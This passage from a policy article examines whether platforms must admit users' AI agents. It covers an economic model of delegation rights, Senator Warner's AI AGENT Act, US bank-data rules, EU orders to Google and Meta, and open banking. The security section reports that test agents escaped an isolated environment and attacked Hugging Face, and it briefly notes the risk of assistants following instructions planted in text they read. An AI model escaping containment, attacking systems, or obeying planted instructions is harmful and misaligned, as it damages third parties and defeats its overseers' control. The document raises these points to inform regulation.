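That is true of the software but not necessarily of the company that runs it. The operator may earn a commission, learn from what its agent sees, or compete with the site. It can also send agents for millions of people at once, which no personal assistant can do. The law can hold a human helper to duties of loyalty and care, but software can't owe duties, so the law would have to place them on the operator. The comparison with medical decisions has another weakness, because a hospital already has a duty to treat its patient,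 whereas a shop can usually choose not to sell.

These comparisons show that platforms already tolerate a good deal of software and human help that they didn't choose, so "we didn't authorise it" is a weak reason on its own for refusing agents. None of them establishes that platforms must admit agents.

### A model of who should hold the veto

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) approaches the question through economics. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do what the account holder may already do, but nothing more. The account stays in the holder's name, and the holder can revoke the delegation. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it doesn't include copying a site's data or demanding a programming interface.

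They compare three arrangements. Under platform control, the platform can block any agent. Under user control, which is close to what Wenger wants, the platform can't block an agent that the user has authorised. Under certified delegation, the platform can block only agents that don't meet a safety standard.

In the model, a user, an agent company and a platform each spend money or effort before they know how they will share the gains. The user sets up tasks, the agent company adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform invests in its own service. They then bargain over the gains, which Zhang and Xu divide using the Shapley value. Under this standard method, each party's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

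Suppose the three parties together create a value of 90. To keep the sums simple, suppose that nobody can create anything alone and that, under platform control, no pair can either. Whoever joins last then adds the whole 90. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 30.

Now suppose the platform loses its veto, and the user and the agent company can create 60 even if it refuses to cooperate.

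| Order of joining | User adds | Agent company adds | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, agent company, platform | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| User, platform, agent company | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Agent company, user, platform | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent company, platform, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform, user, agent company | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Platform, agent company, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 10 |

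If *V* is what all three create and *W* is what the user and the agent company can create without the platform's cooperation, the shares are

user = agent company = *V*/3 + *W*/6, and platform = *V*/3 − *W*/3.

Zhang and Xu's full model also lets the other pairs create some value. For example, the user can shop on the platform without an agent. Counting that value raises the user's and the platform's shares and lowers the agent company's.

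### How the veto affects investment

Suppose the agent company could spend 5 to make its agent work better on this platform, which would raise both *V* and *W* by 12. The spending is worthwhile overall, because it creates 12 for a cost of 5. Under platform control, the company would receive only a third of the 12, which is 4, so it wouldn't spend the money. It would spend the money under user control, because it would then receive 4 + 2 = 6.

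Economists call this problem hold-up. Once the agent company has paid to adapt its agent, the platform can threaten to block it and demand a share of the gains. The company foresees this and invests less. Users face the same problem when deciding whether to spend an evening teaching an agent how they like things done.

User control reduces the platform's share from 30 to 10, but in the model this doesn't weaken its incentive to improve its service. Its spending raises *V* but not *W*, so it receives a third of any improvement under either arrangement. The model is limited as a guide to newspapers because its comparison of platform and user control leaves out the possibility that a newspaper would close if its income fell by two-thirds.

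### Why user control can leave too little spent on safety

Suppose a precaution costs the agent company 5 and prevents 9 of expected harm, such as fraud losses for the platform or leaks of other people's messages. The precaution would be worth taking, but the company wouldn't take it because it would receive only a third of the benefit, or 3.

Giving users control doesn't solve this problem, because the agent company would still receive only a third. Zhang and Xu therefore conclude that the company would spend less on safety than is ideal. They don't show that agents would be less safe than under platform control. In their main simulation, expected harm was slightly lower under user control, because agent companies invested more overall and the model treats safety and performance spending as a single amount. The example here separates the two to make the incentives easier to see.

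### What certification adds

Certification gives companies a reason to make their agents safer, because platforms can't block certified agents. Suppose an agent has to take the precaution above to be certified. Without certification, the platform still controls the agent's access, and the company gets 30. With it, the company gets 40, plus its 3 from the prevented harm, minus the 5 it spent on the precaution, for a total of 38. The company therefore has a reason to take a precaution it would otherwise have skipped. It would pay up to 13 for the precaution and any certification fees combined. If they cost more, it would give up on certification, and the platform could block its agent.

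The platform still does worse than with a veto, since its share is 13 instead of 30. Zhang and Xu require the platform to do at least as well as it would by resisting, after any access fees it receives and after the cost of resisting, such as legal bills and lost customers. If resisting costs 5, the platform needs a fee of at least 12:

13 + 12 = 30 − 5.

Certification makes the user and the agent company better off by a combined 21, so they could afford to pay the platform. Certified delegation could include such a payment, which would partly address publishers' complaint about lost income.

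In Zhang and Xu's simulations, platform control lost 19.5% of the total benefit compared with the best possible outcome, user control lost 17.5% and certified delegation lost 9.5%. Certified delegation performed best in 13 of 14 versions of the model. They chose the inputs to illustrate how the model works, so these percentages aren't estimates for any real market. The same is true of their simulations named after Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and WeChat's with Doubao.

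That result depends on setting the standard well. In the main simulation, certification did better than both alternatives only within about 17% of the range of standards tested. The best standard was also stricter than agent companies would choose to meet without help, so Zhang and Xu suggest meeting it might require subsidies or lower access fees.

### Who would certify agents?

The model doesn't specify who should decide which agents pass. Platforms know their own systems best, but they could set the standard so high that only their own agents met it. Governments don't have that conflict of interest, but they may be too slow to keep up with new agents and attacks. Where a platform competes with the agents it would judge, Zhang and Xu see most promise in independent auditors under public oversight. They add that certification should cover particular tasks, so an agent certified to compare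 products couldn't use that certificate to make payments.

Certifiers would wrongly approve some agents and wrongly reject others. Platforms would therefore need the power to suspend a certified agent that misbehaved, with a recorded reason and a time limit in emergencies, and operators would need a way to appeal. Zhang and Xu would hold operators responsible for agents that exceed their authority, and platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified agents.

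Zhang and Xu's certified delegation differs from Pattison and colleagues' proposal mainly by requiring an agent to pass a safety check before it gets any protection. Pattison and colleagues ask agents to identify themselves and then expect the platform to justify a refusal. Zhang and Xu's check is safer for banks and messaging apps, where a mistake can cost a lot of money or expose other people's conversations, but it may be more than the risk justifies for comparing headphones. A fixed certification fee would be trivial for Meta but could shut out someone who runs OpenClaw at home. Zhang and Xu would allow lighter checks for low-risk tasks such as comparing products, but this would help home users only if those checks were also cheap.

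## Which laws would make platforms admit agents and bind their operators?

A bill before the US Senate roughly resembles the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu modelled. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would give people a right to send an agent to the largest platforms. In return, the agents' operators would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, and put their users' interests first. Without such a law, Americans whose agents are refused have few legal remedies. The European Union already makes some large companies open their systems, but its newest orders help assistants on phones more than agents in shops.

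### Which platforms the bill covers

Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June, three weeks before he introduced the bill. The draft applies to communications, retail and information services, including social media, personal finance and AI, if they had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

The introduced bill seems to differ little from the draft. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, it runs to 25 pages, like the draft, and cites the same statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main duties in the introduced version. Details could still differ, including a 14-day deadline that the draft marked as unsettled.

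Amazon and Walmart almost certainly pass the threshold, and the biggest banks probably do, but most shops don't. A newspaper might pass it only if its free readers counted as customers. Because AI services are on the list, a popular chatbot could have to admit other companies' agents. Meta would also both benefit from the law and be bound by it, since it wants shops to admit Muse but runs social networks that other companies want their agents to enter.

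The draft bill protects "custodial user agents", which it defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent's provider must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they meet the rules, and the FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't make clear whether an agent could start work before that evaluation.

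People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers too, so someone using OpenClaw at home would have the same right of access as Meta but would also have to register.

### A separate entrance for agents

Each covered platform would have to maintain an interface that lets agents manage purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". If a platform lets its own agent use an interface, it would have to offer competing agents one that works equally well. It also couldn't redesign the interface or rewrite its terms to keep agents out unreasonably.

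Davis Wright Tremaine compares this interface to a separate "door" and notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser. The bill therefore wouldn't give Comet's assistant a right to click through Amazon's ordinary pages. Perplexity could register and use the new interface instead, but existing law, including the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, would still govern the browser.

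A separate entrance would also address the banks' objection to shared passwords. The bill directs NIST, a federal standards agency, to find or write standards for credentials that limit what an agent can do and can be revoked by the user.

The draft would let platforms set reasonable limits on how often agents send requests, and charge those that exceed them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide from Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks one price thousands of times an hour. The draft requires any fee to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, which probably rules out a fee for lost advertising income. In Zhang and Xu's model, by contrast, the platform may need compensation for what it loses by giving up its veto. The limit on fees alone would give Amazon a strong reason to oppose the bill.

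### What operators would owe their users

Warner's office describes the agent's duties as "fiduciary-like". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has to put the other person's interests before their own. Under the draft, an agent could not:

- benefit itself to the user's detriment, or cause the user harm that it could reasonably foresee;
- act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
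- use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale;
- hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

It would also have to protect the user's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep a real-time record of what it did. Users couldn't waive these duties, even by agreeing to the operator's terms of service.

An operator would break the duty of loyalty if it sent its user to a $90 pair of headphones to earn a commission when another shop sold the same pair for $85. The guide from Warner's office says operators could still earn money from affiliate links, as long as they don't put their own interests above the user's, and from adverts that don't depend on tracking. Muse's reported preference for well-known merchants would be harder to judge, because it may both protect shoppers from fraud and favour Meta's partners.

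The ban on using data for advertising could matter more to Meta than the rule on commissions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push operators towards subscriptions and flat fees. If Muse learned from a user's Amazon orders that she was expecting a baby, Meta couldn't use that to choose her adverts on Facebook.

The FTC would enforce these duties and could remove an operator from the register. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Federal law already allows penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of an FTC rule, so a breach affecting 10,000 users could in theory cost over $500 million. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue.

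The bill also has no rule for who pays when an agent makes an honest mistake. In an example from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than expected. The bill doesn't divide that loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the operator. It creates a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but the draft directs the group to examine harm to businesses and the government and doesn't mention consumers.

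### When a shop refuses the agent

The draft would let a platform refuse an agent if the agent's provider isn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. A platform could also refuse an agent that fails the platform's security and privacy standards. The platform would have to file those standards with the FTC, which would publish them, and they could go only as far as reasonably necessary to address a threat.

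The table applies these rules to reasons a shop might give.

| Reason for refusing the agent | Allowed under the June draft? |
|---|---|
| The operator hasn't registered | Yes |
| The agent fails a published security standard | Yes, until the operator fixes the problem |
| The agent sends too many requests | The shop may limit or charge it |
| The customer won't see any adverts | No |
| The shop doesn't want to deal with agents | No |

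Suppose the bill becomes law in this form, and a customer asks Muse to buy headphones from Amazon. Amazon refuses the order because its published standards require a signature on every purchase, and Muse didn't provide one. Amazon has to explain the refusal to Meta and report it to the FTC. Meta then has 14 days to fix the problem, and Amazon can keep Muse out until Meta does. If Meta shows on the ninth day that Muse now signs its orders, Amazon has to let Muse back in.

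If Amazon still refuses, Meta can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information Amazon submitted. This test favours the platform because the FTC could not overturn a refusal just because it disagreed with it. Under Pattison and colleagues' principles, the refusal would also fail if a milder measure would have worked.

The right to appeal belongs to the operator, so a customer can appeal only if they run their own agent and therefore count as its provider. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a person who wants headphones this week will probably buy them without the agent.

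The procedure would be more useful to later customers. Amazon would have to state its reason publicly, and if other agents had met the same standard, the FTC could compare how Amazon treated them. Amazon could no longer rely solely on the argument that agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part.

### Goodman's doubts

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet carry them out. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the duty to open an interface with two older American telephone rules. In 1968, regulators required the telephone monopoly to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its network. A 1996 law let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. Both rules helped competitors win customers from an established firm.

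But an AI agent is harder to supervise than a telephone. Goodman thinks the bill requires reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than current systems offer. She writes that models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't reliable enough for such records, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused harm.

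Her objection is strongest where the reason for a choice matters. The draft calls only for records of an agent's actions, and the software around a model can record every tool it uses. Those records would reveal an unauthorised purchase, but not whether an agent picked the $90 headphones because of the commission or because it misjudged what the user wanted. Goodman says mistakes and self-dealing may be hard to tell apart, partly because people often don't know or can't express exactly what they want. An auditor could still look for a pattern across thousands of purchases if the operator recorded the options its agent rejected.

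She doesn't consider the missing technology a fatal flaw, because a law can push companies to develop it. But that takes a capable regulator, and she also doubts the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The regulator's independence matters most for registration, because an operator removed from the register would lose its right to use every covered platform's agent interface at once.

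Independent certifiers could reduce the FTC's influence, because certification would create a presumption that an agent meets its duties, though the FTC would choose which certifiers to approve. The draft bars the FTC from approving a certifier that gets most of its revenue from any single platform or operator. But a certifier could get all of its revenue from five large platforms, in equal shares, and still qualify.

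Security is another difficulty. In July, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the incident supports the bill's security conditions but also raises the question of how many new openings the required interfaces would give attackers.

### Will it pass?

Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

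Its predecessor, the ACCESS Act, never passed Congress in any version. Warner first introduced it in 2019 to make large social networks let users move their data and use outside services. A House version followed in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (2021) explains that the House bill addressed network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, and the cost to users of switching. Warner tried again in 2023 with a U.S. Senate bill, *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2023), which had two Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors.

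According to PolicyRisk's summary, the *ACCESS Act of 2025*, the latest version of that act, would let a registered third party manage a user's interactions, but only on platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users. The later AI AGENT Act would lower the threshold to 50 million, counting customers and subscribers instead of users, and would also cover shops and banks.

Republicans disagree about regulating AI. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican senator blocked another of Warner's AI bills around the end of September. But at a hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who had co-sponsored the 2023 ACCESS Act, called for new rules on AI. He plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Such a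 law could compensate victims of an attack, but it wouldn't necessarily help someone whose agent booked the wrong hotel, or make any platform admit an agent.

### What American law already reaches

The FTC can already act against deceptive practices by any operator or shop. OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, since people rely on it when they decide whether to trust a recommendation. It could also pursue a shop that claimed to welcome agents but secretly slowed them down. It is harder for the FTC to bring a deception case against a company that makes no promise, and it has no general power to make operators loyal to their users.

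The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A shop that openly refuses agents would reply that customers can avoid the injury by doing the shopping themselves. This reply would be weaker if the customer was blind and the site didn't work with a screen reader.

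Antitrust law helps even less. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court held that companies have no general duty to help rivals, but it kept a narrow exception from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that earlier case, a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint lift pass with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. The Court found no good business reason for giving up those sales and upheld a verdict against the company.

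Amazon never had a similar arrangement with Muse, so the exception hardly fits. It would fit better if Walmart dropped Muse after several profitable years to protect its own agent. Even then, a court would first have to find that Walmart had monopoly power.

Congress could also change this part of the law. The Miami Herald reports that in June, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, revived a bill that would bar large platforms from discriminating against outside services. Earlier versions failed after strong opposition from technology companies.

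### Bank data and section 1033

In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already requires financial companies to give consumers information about their own accounts, under rules set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Congress was not thinking of AI in 2010, but an AI agent's operator could argue that it is the customer's representative.

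In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule that would require banks and card companies to provide a free interface through which firms authorised by a customer could read balances and transactions. Those firms could use the data only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer wanted, and would generally need new permission each year. The rule also covered the account details needed to start a payment, but it didn't require banks to let an agent move money.

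Banks immediately sued over the rule. In August 2025 the CFPB reopened it to reconsider who counts as a representative, whether banks may charge fees and how to protect security and privacy. Two months later, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule during that review. As long as that order stands, whether a customer's agent can check a balance depends mainly on the bank's agreements with data companies such as Plaid.

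If the CFPB decides that only someone with a formal duty to the customer, such as a trustee, counts as a representative under section 1033, most agent operators would not qualify. Warner's bill would give operators a similar duty, so it could also strengthen their claim to bank data.

### Europe's orders to Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", the large companies through which many businesses reach their customers. Under Article 6(7), Google must give outside developers free and effective access to the features of its Android phone software. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services this access. The order covers 11 features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

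BTW Media says these include voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps and the use of AI models on the phone. Google must make most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. Users could then start a rival assistant by voice, as they now start Google's, and have it act in their apps.

A second order, issued the same day, requires Google to share anonymised data about search queries, rankings and clicks with eligible search engines, including chatbots that search the web. The European Commission explains in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that only Google can collect such data at scale. The data could help agents avoid depending on Google's results, although it isn't an index of the web.

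The orders specify how Google must comply with the DMA. They include no finding that Google broke the law, so they carry no fine (PPC Land, 2026).

Google says that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone would bypass its security protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). This concern is serious because an assistant that can act in every app could do a lot of damage if it followed instructions planted in text it reads. But Google's own assistant carries the same risk, so the argument better supports setting conditions for all assistants than excluding only rivals.

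The Commission may have accepted part of it. The law blog Wolters Kluwer compares the final order with the Commission's April draft and concludes that the final order returns some control to Google. Google has still challenged both orders at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The orders apply during the appeal unless the court suspends them.

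The Android order binds only Google, so a bank could still refuse an assistant if the bank's app detects it tapping the screen. Some Chinese apps similarly stopped working normally with ByteDance's assistant.

The DMA also covers Amazon's marketplace, so Amazon has to let customers, and services they authorise, retrieve the customer's data free of charge and in real time. An agent could use this right to read past orders, but not to place new ones.

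Another EU law, the Data Act, has applied since September 2025. It lets people who use connected products, such as cars and thermostats, share their data from those products with any company they choose except a DMA gatekeeper. An agent could therefore check how much electricity a user's heat pump uses before comparing energy tariffs. The act doesn't require an energy company's website to let the agent sign up for a tariff.

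### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta wants shops to admit Muse, but it has kept rival assistants out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude companies whose main product is a general AI assistant. People had been using assistants such as ChatGPT by messaging them there. Shops could still use AI to answer their customers on WhatsApp.

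In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. In March, Meta said it would readmit rivals in Europe for a year and charge them a fee.

These cases rest on ordinary competition law, so authorities can act without a special rule on agents. They can also issue a temporary order, which works faster than a full investigation. But they have to show that the company dominates a market and that the exclusion is likely to harm competition, which would be hard to do with most shops. The dispute is about whether people can chat with a rival assistant inside WhatsApp, not whether an agent may read a user's WhatsApp messages or send messages in their name.

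### Licensed access in British and European banking

Britain and the EU already make banks admit companies that act for their customers. Under payment laws that took effect in 2018, a licensed firm can read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer explicitly agrees. The bank can't insist on a contract with the firm first. It can block the firm on evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and normally has to report the block to the regulator.

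An AI operator can use the same route if it has a licence or works through a licensed firm. The customer usually has to confirm each payment, for example with a fingerprint or a code, so the agent can prepare a payment but not complete it alone. The bank generally refunds the customer for an unauthorised payment first, then recovers the money from the payment firm if that firm was responsible. An American who has given an agent a bank password has much less protection.

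This is probably the best evidence that a right like the one in Warner's bill can work, because banks are among the most security-conscious platforms. However, it covers only a few well-defined actions by licensed firms. An agent that buys, posts and changes settings across many kinds of service would be much harder to license.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar schemes in other industries. These could allow authorised firms to act for customers as well as read their data. Ministers would have to write regulations for each scheme before an agent could rely on it.

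Chinese competition law can support either the agent's operator or the platform. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, bars companies from maliciously making their services incompatible with another company's lawful product. ByteDance could cite that rule if an app shut out its assistant without good reason. The app's owner could cite another rule in the same law, which bars companies from obtaining a competitor's data by getting around technical protections. Neither rule gives the user a right to send an agent.

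### The regimes compared

The American bill is the only one of these measures designed for agents that act across shops, banks and social networks.

| Measure | Who must open | To whom | Main conditions | What the operator owes the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Services with over 50 million US customers | Agents from registered providers | User's consent, published security standards | Loyalty, care, privacy and records |
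| US section 1033 rule (enforcement barred in October 2025) | Banks and card companies | Firms the customer authorises | Permission renewed each year | Use of data only for the service requested |
| EU order on Android (under appeal) | Google | Competing AI services | Free access to 11 features | General privacy and consumer law only |
| EU and British payment laws | Banks and other payment-account providers | Licensed payment firms | Explicit consent, usually confirmation of each payment | Secure handling and use of data only for the service requested |

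None of these measures would require a shop with a million customers to admit an agent. Even if Congress passed Warner's bill, two of the five shops in the headphone errand could still refuse the agent if they were that small. But an agent that could rely on admission only to the largest shops might send them more of its users' business, which would give small shops a reason to admit it too.
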